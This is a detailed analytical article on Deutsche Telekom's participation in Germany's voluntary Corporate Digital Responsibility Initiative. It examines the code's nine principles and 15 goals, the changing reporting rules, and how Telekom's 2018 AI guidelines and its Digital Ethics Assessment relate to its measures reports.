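# Deutsche Telekom and Germany's Corporate Digital Responsibility Initiative

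## How the initiative began and what Telekom did in it

The Corporate Digital Responsibility Initiative (CDR Initiative) is a German government platform on which companies promise to do more than the law requires in how they use data, algorithms and digital services. The Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection (BMJV) launched it in May 2018 with six companies, including Deutsche Telekom AG (Telekom), the telecommunications group from Bonn. In June 2021, Telekom was also among the first five signatories of the initiative's code, a voluntary commitment with nine principles and 15 goals.

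Corporate digital responsibility (CDR) is an offshoot of corporate social responsibility, the idea that a company has duties to society beyond making a profit and obeying the law. The BMJV's *Digitalisierung verantwortungsvoll gestalten* (2018), a ministry press release of 8 October, defined CDR as voluntary business activity in the digital field that goes beyond what the law prescribes today and actively shapes the digital world to society's benefit. The companies later used almost the same definition in the CDR Initiative's *Corporate Digital Responsibility-Kodex* (2021), adding that the activity should serve consumers in particular. Running free courses on online safety for pensioners therefore counts as CDR, but obtaining consent before tracking customers does not, because the law requires it. As new laws on digital services make some voluntary conduct compulsory, that conduct stops counting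 as CDR.

### Why a ministry chose a voluntary platform

In *Kastrop*, an interview for the news service Tagesspiegel Background, Rusch (2021) asked Christian Kastrop, then the ministry's state secretary for consumer policy and digital society, why a ministry that drafts laws should ask companies for promises. Kastrop answered that digital technology moves so fast that lawmakers are practically always behind. He did not want to regulate away every innovation in which someone saw a possible risk. He also thought that companies had a selfish reason to cooperate, because new products need public acceptance and consumers' trust is valuable. He was sure that the commitment would benefit the members in the long run, including commercially.

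Kastrop called law the red line and did not offer the platform as a substitute for it. In the same conversation, he asked for a ban on dark patterns, screen designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. He also pointed to three European laws then under negotiation: the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act. He wanted strong civil society watchdogs as well.

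His interviewers objected that five signatories were not many, and that the companies that cause trouble are surely the ones that do not want to take responsibility. Kastrop called the five a strong start, given their reach, and said he particularly wanted banks, insurers and intermediary platforms to join. But he conceded that companies still hoping to earn money from data in trade with other businesses tended to hesitate, while those that sell to consumers found the initiative attractive. If consumer trust is the incentive to join, it is weakest for companies that consumers never deal with directly, including some that trade in consumers' data.

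Kastrop was also much stricter about the AI Act than about his own platform. He objected to letting companies primarily certify themselves under the Act and wanted outside inspectors, either public authorities or bodies such as the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection associations. In the CDR Initiative, each company alone is responsible for the content of its report. The two positions are compatible as long as the platform only supplements the law, but they suggest that the ministry did not consider a company's own assurance enough where the risks are high.

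### From the launch to the code

Katarina Barley was the minister at the launch. Her first partners were Deutsche Telekom, the appliance maker Miele, the retailer Otto Group, the software company SAP, the mobile operator Telefónica Deutschland and the newspaper Die Zeit. The editor-in-chief of ZEIT Online spoke for Die Zeit. On 8 October 2018, Barley met board members and senior representatives of the six partners to discuss principles for corporate digital responsibility.

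After five months, the group's results were preliminary. According to the BMJV, it had clarified the basic terms, drafted first guiding principles, identified fields of action and agreed on how to proceed. Barley hoped that CDR would become as established a term as corporate social responsibility, and as much of a distinction for companies. She also wanted more companies to follow the example and sign a voluntary commitment.

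She described the founders as companies that already took digital responsibility. SAP, for instance, had just published guidelines on artificial intelligence and set up an external ethics board. Telekom adopted its own AI guidelines in 2018. A group chosen this way will have good practice to report from the first day, so its later reports don't by themselves show that the initiative changed anything.

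The ministry planned to derive its principles from concrete scenarios and to open the initiative to other companies, civil society and academia in spring 2019. The scenario method appeared on 2 April 2019. The CDR Initiative describes it in its list of publications as a way to identify the consequences of digital transformation through realistic case examples. A paper linking CDR measures to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals followed in November 2020.

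The initiative dates its code 9 June 2021, and the ministry and the companies published it on 28 June. Two outside experts worked on it for the ministry: Alexander Brink, a professor of business ethics, and Frank Esselmann of concern, a consultancy spun off from Brink's university. In the University of Bayreuth's *Academic support from Bayreuth* (2021), Brink stressed that the code did not aim to restrict entrepreneurial freedom and that responsibility was in business's own interest. This is close to Kastrop's argument. Brink has since become academic adviser to the initiative's office.

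Telekom, ING Deutschland, Otto Group, Telefónica Deutschland and Zalando signed first. Three of the six founders, Miele, SAP and ZEIT Online, were not among them, and no public document explains why. Kastrop named no companies in his remark about hesitant ones. The remark might fit SAP, which sells mainly to other businesses, but it does not fit Miele, an appliance maker, or ZEIT Online, a newspaper.

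### Telekom's own part

Thomas Kremer, the management board member responsible for data privacy, legal affairs and compliance, was the first to speak publicly for Telekom in the initiative. In the October 2018 press release, he argued that because Telekom drives digitalisation through its networks and products, handling the opportunities and risks responsibly was central to its work. He named data protection, media literacy and the ethical use of new technologies as the tasks ahead.

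No public record shows which parts of the code Telekom shaped. The signatories write as "we" throughout, and the text does not attribute any principle or goal to a particular company. The code covers Kremer's themes of data handling and education, but these are so general that any of the founders could have raised them.

The period after the signing is better documented. On 20 September 2021 the initiative published a best-practice entry from Telekom about a campaign against hate on the internet. Telekom reasoned that so much of life has moved online that taking part in the digital world now means taking part in society, and that hatred keeps people out. The campaign was older than the code. In its *Corporate Responsibility Report 2025*, Telekom says its "No Hate Speech" initiative began in 2020, with the slogan "Words must not become a weapon". By 2025 six of the group's national companies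 elsewhere in Europe were taking part, and Telekom put the number of people reached that year at more than 7.2 million. The entry therefore documents a lasting programme, but it is not evidence that membership produced it, and Telekom does not mention the ministry's platform in its own account of the campaign.

Telekom then published two measures reports, which list what a member does under each goal of the code. The first, Deutsche Telekom's *CDR-Kodex Maßnahmenbericht* (2022), came out on 5 July 2022, the day the initiative first published such reports. The second, Deutsche Telekom's *CDR-Kodex Maßnahmenbericht* (2023), is dated 6 July 2023. Chief executive Timotheus Höttges provided its introduction, so by then the subject had reached the top of the company, at least formally. Group Corporate Responsibility, in Höttges's own area, led the work with Law & Integrity, in the board area for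 human resources and legal affairs. Contacts from all the other board areas contributed.

These people went through many documents, questionnaires and interviews and identified activities that served digital responsibility. That sounds more like taking stock of existing work than launching new projects, although Telekom added that its departments were planning further activities. When the company writes about CDR, it often means its own framework rather than the government's platform. It calls that framework "Corporate Digital Responsibility @Deutsche Telekom", and the caption under Höttges's text refers to the CDR initiative "of Deutsche Telekom".

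There is little record of Telekom's part in the initiative's conferences and joint publications. The initiative held its fourth conference in November 2023, its fifth in November 2024 and another in October 2025, with online sessions in between. Its list of these events includes the Otto Group as partner of a July 2025 session on generative AI, but not Telekom. In July 2023 the initiative also published a white paper on disinformation and hate speech, a subject on which Telekom had plenty to contribute, but its announcement did not name the companies involved. Two anthologies grew out of the 2023 and 2024 conferences. The initiative lists their contributors without employers, so Telekom staff may well be among them.

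### New ministries, new members

The initiative has moved between ministries twice, each time because responsibility for consumer protection moved. After the change of government in December 2021, it went to the environment ministry (BMUV), and both of Telekom's measures reports describe it as the BMUV's initiative. In 2025, it returned to the justice ministry along with consumer protection. By that November, in the CDR Initiative's *First CDR-Report published by our member Atruvia* (2025), the office was again presenting it as the justice ministry's initiative.

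Membership grew slowly. The CDR Initiative gained the health insurer BARMER at the end of 2021 and the bank DKB in July 2023, both the kinds of company Kastrop had hoped for. Then Zalando, one of its best-known members, left. In the CDR Initiative's *After successful collaboration* (2024), a notice of 29 May, the office thanked Zalando for its contribution and regretted its departure, but gave no reason for it.

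Four companies had joined in the same month, as the CDR Initiative (2024) announced two weeks later:

- Atruvia, which runs IT for Germany's cooperative banks
- bitkasten, which digitises postal communication
- Markgraf, a construction company with over 1,000 employees
- New Work, the owner of the career network XING and the employer-review site kununu

This increased the number of companies in the initiative, but its effect on public reach was less clear, because among the newcomers only New Work, with 21 million XING members, deals directly with a mass public as Zalando does. The newcomers also only partly fit Kastrop's expectation that the appeal would be strongest for companies that sell to consumers, since Atruvia's customers are banks.

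Since spring 2025, organisations have had a second way to take part, the development partnership, which the office presented in the CDR Initiative's *CDR in practice* (2025). An organisation fills in a short self-check, discusses the result in a workshop with the initiative and chooses which topics and measures to tackle first. It can join even if it has done little in this area before. According to the CDR Initiative, the health-sector company Mobil ISC became a partner in December 2025, the educational publisher Cornelsen in February 2026 and the email provider Tuta in April 2026. The consumer foundation Deutsche Stiftung Verbraucherschutz also joined in April 2026, as a "thematic partner". The initiative's page for interested companies, *Digital ethics is a success factor*, presents partnership and membership as separate options and connects only membership with the code, so new partners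 are not necessarily signatories.

### Is Telekom still a member?

The main evidence that Telekom is still part of the initiative is its profile on the initiative's website, the CDR Initiative's *Deutsche Telekom*, which was still online in August 2026. But the profile proves little about the present, because nobody has updated it for years. Its staff figure, 226,300 worldwide, dates from the end of 2020, and its only best practice is the entry on online hate from September 2021. Other parts of the site are also out of date. In 2026 the home page footer still pointed to the environment ministry, months after the initiative had gone back to the justice ministry.

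Telekom's own publications mildly suggest the opposite. The overview of memberships and cooperations in Deutsche Telekom's *Corporate Responsibility Report 2025* lists dozens of names, from the digital industry association Bitkom to HateAid, a group that supports victims of online abuse, but not the CDR Initiative. The overview also includes voluntary commitments such as the UN Global Compact, so the initiative would have fitted. In the German edition, *Corporate Responsibility Bericht 2025*, the chapter on consumer protection describes the company's work on consumer policy but does not mention the initiative either.

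The CDR Initiative is also missing from Telekom's entry in the federal lobby register, where companies that seek to influence parliament or government must disclose their memberships. The entry of 6 May 2026, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Deutsche Telekom AG* (2026), lists 53 memberships. This omission is weaker evidence, because most of the 53 are registered associations, foundations and business federations, and Telekom may not regard a ministry's platform as a membership it has to declare. However, the list does include Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network that federal ministries lead together with industry.

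The lack of a recent measures report from Telekom doesn't settle the question either. Its last traceable report dates from July 2023, when members had to report every year. Under the current rule, in the CDR Initiative's *CDR Code and Reports*, one report is enough, with updates as required, so a member can go years without reporting and still follow the rules.

The initiative announced Zalando's exit, but its announcements from December 2025 to April 2026 include no such notice for Telekom. This is slight evidence that Telekom is still a member, but the evidence overall is inconclusive. Telekom demonstrably took part until July 2023. Since then, it has either remained a member without visible activity or left without a traceable announcement.

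## What the code asks of a company and how compliance is reported

A company that signs the code accepts nine general principles and 15 goals, and promises to report what it does about them. The CDR Initiative's *Code of Corporate Digital Responsibility* (2021), the English version of the text, commits signatories to use technical systems in line with core social values such as democracy and equal treatment, put people at the centre, offer consumers benefits in proportion to the risks, and design systems with the aim of avoiding harm. Signatories also promise to respect consumers' self-determination, treat them fairly, explain in understandable terms the systems that significantly affect them, keep humans responsible, and contribute to sustainable development.

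The principle on responsibility is the most precise of the nine. Final responsibility for the design and use of a technical system must lie with a clearly designated person, never with the system itself. If software wrongly refuses a customer a contract, the company can't blame the algorithm. But the company can still let software make decisions without human review, as long as somebody is in charge of the software, and it doesn't have to tell customers who that person is.

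### The 15 goals

The goals turn the principles into tasks. Almost half of them concern data.

| Field of action | Goal | What the signatory promises |
|---|---|---|
| Data handling | Bias | To counter the risk actively when designing algorithmic systems |
| | Profiling | To put responsibility, transparency and fairness at the centre |
| | Consumer autonomy | To design products and processes so that consumers can decide for themselves |
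| | Responsible technology design | To encourage it as far as possible |
| | Data inside the company | To ensure that responsible handling plays a central role |
| | Data beyond the company | To take responsibility in the value chain as far as possible |
| | Data and cyber security | To improve security systems systematically |
| Education | Opportunities and risks | To inform employees, and to aim to inform customers |
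| | Ethical questions | To aim to give employees guidance |
| Climate and resources | Digital solutions for the environment | To aim to develop or support more of them |
| | Greener digital technology | To make it an objective, over the whole lifecycle |
| Employee involvement | Preparation for change | To inform and support employees, as far as possible |
| | A say in the transformation | To promote exchange between management and staff |
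| Inclusion | Participation | To research, develop or promote solutions for as many people as possible |
| | Access barriers | To aim to minimise them within the business model |

Bias here means an unintended, systematic distortion in an algorithmic system. The companies concede that they cannot foresee its effects and therefore cannot reliably avoid it. They promise to work against the risk when they design technology and processes, so a biased result does not in itself break the promise. Boin (2022) overstates this commitment in the Central European University master's thesis *Farce, Frankenstein, or Future Model?*, summarising the goal as "a bias-free design of algorithms".

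The companies make a vaguer promise about profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to infer or predict things about a person. They acknowledge that it can have relevant effects on consumers in individual cases, but they do not rule out any kind of profiling or promise, under this goal, to tell customers about it.

A company that processes data knows more than its customers do, so under the autonomy goal signatories commit to designing products and processes that leave consumers able to make their own decisions. The security goal, one of 15, requires companies to consider security from the start of development, systematically avoid gaps at roll-out and in operation, and set up effective management systems.

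### How firm the promises are

Seven of the 15 goals state without qualification what the company does, in phrases such as "we ensure" or "we actively counter". Three are qualified by "as far as possible". For two of these, the German text published by the CDR Initiative has "im Rahmen unserer Möglichkeiten", or "within our means". Four goals are only aims. The remaining goal is split. Companies "undertake" to prepare their employees for the opportunities and risks of digitalisation but only "aim" to offer their customers something comparable, which is odd in a code written mainly for consumers.

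The code is firmest on data, where five of the seven goals are unqualified, compared with two of the eight other goals. But none of the 15 contains a number, a deadline or a threshold. Some vagueness is unavoidable in a text that has to suit a bank, a fashion retailer and a mobile operator, but it makes a breach very hard to prove. A failure to report is easier to prove, because anyone can check whether a report has appeared.

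The strength of the wording also depends on the version. Only the German text has a signature line, so it presumably counts where the versions differ. In the German text, the companies promise that consumers will not face discrimination, while in the English text they promise only that consumers will not be "unfairly discriminated against". According to the CDR Initiative's web page *Our objectives*, the benefits to consumers "must far outweigh the risks", but the signed code requires only an appropriate balance between the two. On the website, products are also to be designed so that they do no harm, whereas the companies signed up only to the aim of avoiding harm. The website's stronger wording on benefits and risks already appears in research on the code, in Boin's summary.

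### Only consumers in Germany

In the closing clause, signatories agree to follow the principles "in our business activities with consumers in Germany" and to pursue the goals. This excludes consumers abroad and business customers. Telekom has subsidiaries in other European countries and the United States, so much of the group's business falls outside the commitment. In the German sentence, the limit comes before both verbs, so it can also apply to the goals, although the goals on employees make little sense if read that way.

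Members can still report on activities beyond this limit. In its 2023 report, Deutsche Telekom lists a T-Mobile US project that provides free internet services and mobile hotspots to underserved households with school-age children. The company says that by the end of 2022, T-Mobile US and its partners had offered affordable internet access to 5.3 million pupils. Telekom also lists Ecoshift, a platform on which businesses can track carbon emissions from staff travel. Neither example shows how well Telekom keeps its promise to consumers in Germany, though both may be worthwhile.

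### How a company reports

The CDR Initiative sets a few rules for the measures reports, and the published reports show how members apply them:

1. The company goes through the goals and names at least one measure for each. It can leave a goal out only if it gives a reason.
2. It can list the same measure under several goals.
3. It gives each measure a status, such as "umgesetzt" (implemented) or "in Planung" (planned).
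4. It describes the measure in a short text, usually with a link to further information.
5. It publishes the report and bears sole responsibility for the content.

The reports are supposed to focus on measures that go beyond the law or implement it in a particularly consumer-friendly way. The second option is looser than the initiative's definition of CDR, because it lets a company report on how it fulfils a legal duty. For example, Telefónica Deutschland's *CDR-Kodex Maßnahmenbericht* (2022) opens its entry on privacy by design by explaining that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires it. It then mentions tools and checklists that help employees with data protection, partly beyond what the law demands.

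Signatories also promise to aim to continuously make their measures more effective. The report format has no fixed place for a start date, a target or a measured result, so readers usually can't tell whether a measure has become more effective.

### Standard sentences with different contents

Many of the measures in the data field look like individual promises but are standard wording. Telekom and Telefónica use the same four sentences on profiling, word for word. Both state that they:

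- inform customers when they use customer data to create profiles
- do not design systems to exploit users' weaknesses or manipulate their behaviour
- take steps to prevent algorithms from systematically excluding groups without a legitimate reason
- do not use data or analyses that typical customers would not expect, for instance because they reveal sexual orientation or mental health

These sentences are much more concrete than the profiling goal. Their common source is probably the "Reporting requirements and questionnaire", a separate document that the English version of the code refers to.

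Companies can choose which of the sentences to use. Telekom states under the bias goal that its algorithmic systems do not reproduce an unfair status quo, while Telefónica leaves this sentence out. The health insurer BARMER's *CDR-Kodex Maßnahmenbericht* (2023) has the same first sentence on bias as Telekom's report, about making staff aware of the risk, but it adapts other sentences and adds many of its own. BARMER says it guarantees a state-of-the-art level of data protection, while Telekom and Telefónica say they "aim" to. It also admits that strict security makes logging in more cumbersome and puts some of its members off using its digital services. The IT company Atruvia, which reported for the first time in 2025, uses its own wording, although its sentence on bias does little more than paraphrase the goal.

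The text under each sentence is therefore more informative than the sentence itself, and the status can mislead. One standard measure is to explain profiling to customers on request, even where the law doesn't require it. In 2022 Telefónica marked this as planned, although it said it already told people on request why it had refused them a contract. In 2023 Telekom marked it as implemented, but its text describes which call data it stores and for how long, and does not explain profiling.

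### One goal from the code to the report

Outside the data field, Telekom gives most of its measures their own titles. One such measure falls under the inclusion goal on participation. Under this goal, the code's signatories promise to engage in "researching, developing or promoting" solutions that help as many people as possible take part in digital life, and to keep in mind people whose situation makes access particularly difficult.

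Telekom's first entry under this goal is a customer hotline for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, marked as implemented. Customers and advisers communicate in sign language over live video chat. Trained staff also give advice in simple language by text chat. Telekom says up to 50 people a day use the hotline.

The hotline fits the goal well and on its own satisfies the rule of one measure per goal. But Telekom set it up in 2003, 15 years before the initiative began and 18 years before the code. "Implemented" means only that a measure exists. The figure of 50 people shows that customers use the service, but Telekom gives no earlier figure and does not report how long callers wait or whether the advice solves their problems.

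Telekom lists five more measures under the same goal, including a service vehicle that tours rural areas, mobile phones with large keys for older people, and a comparatively cheap 5G smartphone. The phones may well make digital life more accessible, but they are also ordinary products that Telekom sells. A large company can easily exceed the minimum of one measure with entries like these, so the number of measures is a poor guide to the effort behind them.

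### From yearly reports to a single one

The English version of the code contains the original duty to report "annually". When the first reports came out in July 2022, the CDR Initiative announced in *CDR Conference and Reports 2022* (2022) that they would appear every year from then on. The CDR Initiative (2023) repeated this duty when it presented the second round on 6 July 2023.

By November 2025 the duty no longer applied. According to the initiative's preface to Atruvia's *CDR-Kodex Maßnahmenbericht* (2025), each member must publish a report at least once and then update it when there is reason to. The initiative's website gave the same rule in January 2026. The change therefore came between July 2023 and November 2025, but the initiative has published neither an exact date nor an explanation.

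The newer members' reports suggest that yearly reporting had already slipped by the summer of 2025. Of the companies that joined in May 2024, Markgraf published its first report in September 2025 (CDR Initiative, *First CDR-Report published by our member MARKGRAF*, 2025), and Atruvia followed in November. Either the yearly rule no longer applied, new members had extra time, or nobody enforced the rule.

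The initiative now also publishes individual measures between reports, such as the Otto Group's internal AI assistant, ogGPT, which it presented in December 2025. Presenting measures individually may be more useful to other companies than a long yearly document full of repeated entries. But companies will prefer to present their successes, whereas a regular report on all 15 goals also shows where little has changed. Some members still update their reports, and the CDR Initiative's member profile *BARMER* includes one dated 6 July 2025.

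The initiative was able to relax the reporting rule without changing the German code, because the companies promise there only to report according to the "agreed reporting rules". The English version still has the word "annually", which no longer matches the practice. Relaxing the rule weakens the one promise that outsiders could easily check.

### No audit and no penalty

The code does not provide for audits, sanctions or a complaints procedure, although its last page gives contact details for the ministry. The separate reporting requirements on the initiative's website add no stricter terms. A company that skips a goal without giving a reason faces no stated consequence.

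Boin calls the code the "binding part" of a voluntary initiative, and it is binding in the sense that members must sign it and cannot pick only the goals they like. But the main pressure to comply is publicity. Merbecks (2021) observed in the journal *Betriebs-Berater*, in the September after the signing, that the ministry was so far appealing to companies' own sense of responsibility.

Leaving is also easy, since the code has no notice period or exit penalty. A company that leaves loses its public status as a member and its place in the members' internal exchange. Boin describes two formats for this exchange. A "circle of excellence" for signatories began in February 2021, and expert panels of specialists from the departments concerned followed in January 2022.

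The development partnership has reduced even this loss, because partners can also exchange ideas with members, according to the CDR Initiative's *Thematic partnership* (2025). The remaining risk is to a company's reputation, and the initiative's friendly notice on Zalando's exit did not increase it.

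## How Telekom's AI and data measures relate to its own guidelines

Most of what Telekom reports about AI under the code is based on guidelines it adopted in 2018, three years before it signed the code. Its 2023 report lists 68 measures, 30 of them on data. Ten of the 68 use the AI guidelines or tools derived from them. The entries are convincing where the company already had its own rule or procedure. On profiling and manipulative design, Telekom mostly refers to the law or writes about something else.

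### The AI guidelines of 2018

Deutsche Telekom (2022) dates its work on responsible digitalisation to 2017. The AI guidelines followed a year later. *We need a digital ethics policy* describes how Telekom's chief compliance officer, Manuela Mackert, asked all units that used or developed AI to draw up a common policy. Specialists from IT security, data privacy, finance and customer service took part, as did T-Systems, the group's IT services subsidiary. Telekom also consulted outsiders, including Microsoft, Google, Stanford and OpenAI, but names no consumer organisation among them.

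On Telekom's website, Verena Fulde sums up each of the nine guidelines in a line:

1. **Responsible:** it is clear who is responsible for which AI system.
2. **Careful:** AI systems follow rules that humans define.
3. **Supporting:** AI should make customers' lives simpler.
4. **Transparent:** customers know when they are communicating with an AI and how Telekom uses their data.
5. **Secure:** Telekom protects customer data against unwanted access from outside.
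6. **Reliable:** good preparation comes before a good result.
7. **Trustworthy:** Telekom is always ready to intervene in AI systems to prevent or reduce damage.
8. **Cooperative:** humans and machines complement each other.
9. **Illustrative:** Telekom spreads knowledge about AI and teaches the skills it requires.

Some of Telekom's AI guidelines are precise enough to check. In 2018 the company promised to name a responsible person for every AI system and every AI function from the start, and to be able to switch off its systems at any time. The guideline on reliability is harder to check because it rules out very little.

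None of the nine short versions mentions bias, although Telekom said one reason for having a policy was that AI can adopt prejudices. In both measures reports, however, Telekom says the guidelines create an expectation that algorithms are tested beforehand and run without bias. No company is likely to meet this standard in full, and it is stricter than the code, whose signatories concede that they cannot reliably avoid bias.

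The current web version of Deutsche Telekom's *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* calls the guidelines "binding". Telekom imposed them on itself, so they bind its staff, but customers cannot enforce them.

### A framework of its own

Deutsche Telekom announced a paper on its approach to CDR in a press release, *Corporate Digital Responsibility*, on 9 June 2022, less than four weeks before its first measures report. The core of the approach is a diagram of a house, which Telekom explains in *House of Digital Responsibility*. The roof stands for a human-centred attitude, and the foundation consists of law, human rights and corporate values. Between them are four action areas: digital ethics, digital participation, future work, and climate and resource protection.

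The overlap with the code's five fields is large. Climate protection appears in both under the same name, and future work roughly matches the code's field on employee involvement. Digital participation covers inclusion and much of education, because Telekom counts teaching people to use the internet confidently as part of it.

The code and the House differ most on data. Data is the code's largest field, but in the House, privacy and security are general principles that support all four action areas. Digital ethics is the action area closest to the code's data field, but it is not broken down into specific tasks in the same way.

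In other respects, Telekom's framework is wider than the code. It covers employees, shareholders and business partners as well as customers, and it isn't limited to Germany. It also counts legal compliance as part of digital responsibility, whereas the initiative defines CDR as going beyond what the law requires. This may explain why several of Telekom's data entries go no further than legal compliance.

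### The tools behind the promises

Telekom uses four main tools to put the AI guidelines into practice. A professional ethics guide gives developers methods and tips. The Digital Ethics Assessment checks products with AI components. The supplier code has included content from the guidelines since 2020, and in 2022 Telekom set up a digital ethics team in its legal and integrity department. The table shows what the company has disclosed about each tool in its measures reports, alongside the guidelines.

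| Topic | AI guidelines | Professional ethics guide | Digital Ethics Assessment | Supplier code | Digital ethics team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Algorithms should run without bias, after testing | General methods and tips | Telekom's answer to the measure on analysing bias | Nothing specific | General advice |
| Human control | Readiness to intervene | Humans always remain responsible | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | General advice |
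| Non-discrimination | AI follows human rules | AI must comply with anti-discrimination rules | Checks that developers avoid discrimination | General duty to obey the law | General advice |
| Responsibility | Clear responsibility for each AI system | One person answers for each part of a system | Checks responsibilities | Clearly defined responsibilities | General advice |

Of the four topics, Telekom's measures cover responsibility best and human control least. The code's signatories can report a measure under which people keep control of algorithmic systems and can intervene. Telekom marks this measure as implemented, but its entry is about who is responsible for a system, and a responsible person may still have no means of stopping the software. Telekom's 2018 promise that it can switch off its AI systems at any time would have fit the measure better, but the entry doesn't mention it.

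The professional ethics guide also carries less weight than its place in the reports suggests. Telekom cites it under human control, discrimination and employee involvement. The German reports describe it as "selbstverpflichtend", or self-binding, and Deutsche Telekom's *What that means for our employees* describes it as "self-imposed". The current version, *What this means for our employees*, calls it a "voluntary guide", though the change may only be a new translation. Either way, the guide offers best practices, and neither report shows whether developers follow them.

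The supplier code is firmer, in that new suppliers must accept its requirements before Telekom considers them. The company says it regularly monitors compliance during the business relationship. The code's AI provisions focus on data security, transparency and clear responsibilities. Telekom gives no figures on suppliers that failed to comply.

### How the Digital Ethics Assessment works

The assessment matters most for the code's goal on bias, because it is the only one of these tools that examines individual products. Telekom built it onto the Privacy and Security Assessment (PSA), its existing quality procedure. From the two measures reports, the process looks like this:

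1. Telekom sorts new projects and system updates by the data they process, how open they are to attack from the public internet, and how complex they are.
2. Security and privacy experts advise on and examine the particularly critical and complex ones.
3. These projects need explicit approval before they go live.
4. If a product contains AI, the Digital Ethics Assessment adds a check against the AI guidelines, covering documentation, responsibilities and the avoidance of discrimination.

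Telekom doesn't say at what stage the ethics check takes place, who carries it out or what counts as a pass. It is also unclear whether a bad result can stop a launch. The approval requirement is part of the PSA, and Telekom mentions it only in connection with security and privacy.

Because developers have to go through the PSA anyway, an ethics check built into it is harder to forget than a separate one. Detecon, a consultancy that belongs to the Telekom group and helped create Telekom's digital ethics framework, makes the related point on a marketing page that companies find it hard to turn ethical guidelines into working instructions.

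But the PSA sorts projects by security and privacy risk, not by the risk of unfairness. A program that decides which callers reach an adviser first might use little personal data and have no connection to the public internet, yet consistently disadvantage older customers. Telekom hasn't said whether the depth of the ethics check depends on the PSA category. If it does, such a program could get too little attention.

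None of the 30 data entries reports results either, such as the number of products assessed, the problems found or the changes that followed. Telekom does provide other figures, including the roughly 200 experts who monitor its systems for cyberattacks.

### The chatbot audit that disappeared

The 2022 report cited one piece of outside evidence on bias, an external audit of Deutsche Telekom's voicebots and chatbots for business customers. Telekom said it had commissioned the audit to check them against AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The criteria include freedom from prejudice, transparency, reliability and data quality. Telekom cited the audit under two measures, saying under one that it was the first company in Germany to undergo the check and under the other that it was one of the first.

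In 2023 the audit no longer appeared in either. Telekom now cited trained data specialists, regular seminars and an internal discussion platform to support its claim that its algorithms do not reproduce an unfair status quo. These measures may reduce bias, but they can't show that a system is fair.

The replacement under the other measure is worse. Telekom says it regularly checks whether complex models with significant effects on customers work correctly. Its evidence in 2023 was a data privacy audit. Every two years, Telekom surveys a random 15% of the group's employees online and also carries out on-site inspections. The audit might show whether staff know the privacy rules, but it doesn't test whether a model makes correct predictions.

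Telekom gave no reason for dropping the chatbots, though it may have had a good one, since they served business customers and the code covers consumers. It didn't replace them with an audited consumer product, so only Telekom's own statements support the 2023 entries under the bias goal.

### Data entries that stop at the law

The number of measures stayed at 68 from 2022 to 2023, and Telekom marked all of them as implemented in both years. It did not list the further activities its departments were planning. The data field grew from 28 entries to 30. The two new entries, both weak, concern manipulative design and the explanation of profiling, which the first report had not covered.

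To support its promise on manipulative design, Telekom says that it gives customers clear information about its products, strictly follows the Telecommunications Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and uses mobile traffic data for billing and fixing faults. None of this is about the design of a website or an app. A relevant entry would explain, for example, how Telekom tests its consent or cancellation screens.

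The entry on explaining profiling is detailed, but it covers call records instead. Telekom stores the time, the duration and the number called, and for mobile calls also the radio cell. It gives a storage period of 80 days, but only for as long as billing requires the data. For flat-rate customers who don't want an itemised bill, it usually deletes the data at once, and after seven days at the latest. Customers may find this useful, but they can't learn from it what Telekom can infer from the data.

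Two other entries contain claims that go too far:

- **Television data:** To back up its promise not to use analyses that customers wouldn't expect, Telekom says it does not collect especially sensitive data. But its MagentaTV service stores information about the content customers choose, and viewing habits can hint at a person's politics or sexuality without anyone asking. What matters is which analyses Telekom runs, and here it says only that they serve to carry out and improve the contract.
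- **Voice recognition:** For its voice ID service, Telekom stores a mathematical pattern instead of the voice itself and says that this allows no conclusions about individuals. Yet the purpose of the pattern is to identify a caller. The GDPR puts biometric data used for this purpose in its specially protected category.

Elsewhere Telekom goes beyond the law. It says telecoms companies must train new employees in data protection when they start, while it trains staff across the group every two years. It also offers customers a one-page summary of how it processes their data, in addition to the formal privacy notice. The summary is the kind of measure the code was made for, because it is voluntary, aimed at consumers and easy to check. The entry on privacy by design is a mixed case, because the GDPR already requires companies to build data protection into their systems, but the PSA's expert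 reviews and approvals may go further.

### Did the code add anything?

The dates suggest that Telekom mainly compiled measures it had in place before the code. Its binding group-wide privacy rules date from 2014, the same year it founded a cybersecurity association with six other large companies. The forum in which it discusses digital ethics with pupils, pensioners and start-ups opened in 2019. At least some of the text is probably older than the code too, because one entry still calls the television service EntertainTV, while another calls it MagentaTV.

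The clearest new step after the signing is the digital ethics team, created in 2022. The team advises employees through a shared mailbox and develops digital ethics across the group. Telekom links the team's work to the coming EU regulation of AI and does not mention the code as a reason for it. Telekom also updated its supplier code in the 2022 reporting year but did not say what changed.

The code did add questions for Telekom to answer. The standard sentences in the data entries match suggestions by the initiative, many of which still appear in the CDR Initiative's *Data handling*, a web page with potential measures for each goal. These suggestions led Telekom to make public statements on profiling and manipulative design, which its nine AI guidelines barely touch. Its poor answers show where it had no ready-made practice to cite, or at least none it wanted to publish.

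Telekom did not take up every suggestion. It has no entry on making it easy for customers to obtain and reuse their personal data, or on designing products that don't require irrelevant personal details. The reporting rules allow these omissions, and the GDPR gives customers rights to their data in any case.

The reports also omit some existing practice. In October 2022, Deutsche Telekom and its group works council agreed on a manifesto that refers to the AI guidelines. It sets a common framework for new systems that affect employees, and the level of participation depends on the risk. The manifesto would have been a strong example for the code's goal of giving employees a say in digital change, but the 2023 report instead lists digital training, a podcast and a careers campaign with the singer Billie Eilish.

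### New principles and new law

In September 2024, after its most recent measures report, Deutsche Telekom (2024) added nine principles for "green" AI, which aim to reduce the energy and resources AI consumes. They fit the code's goal of greener digital technology, but Telekom presented them as an extension of its own guidelines.

In 2026 Deutsche Telekom turned to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The company argues that as agents become more autonomous, access rights, logging and handover to humans must become part of the technical architecture. Its Agentic Hub, a platform for large companies and public authorities, is meant to control when an agent has to pass a case to a person. This is much more concrete than the 2023 entry on human control, but it describes a product for organisations, so it gives little information about the AI that Telekom uses with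 consumers.

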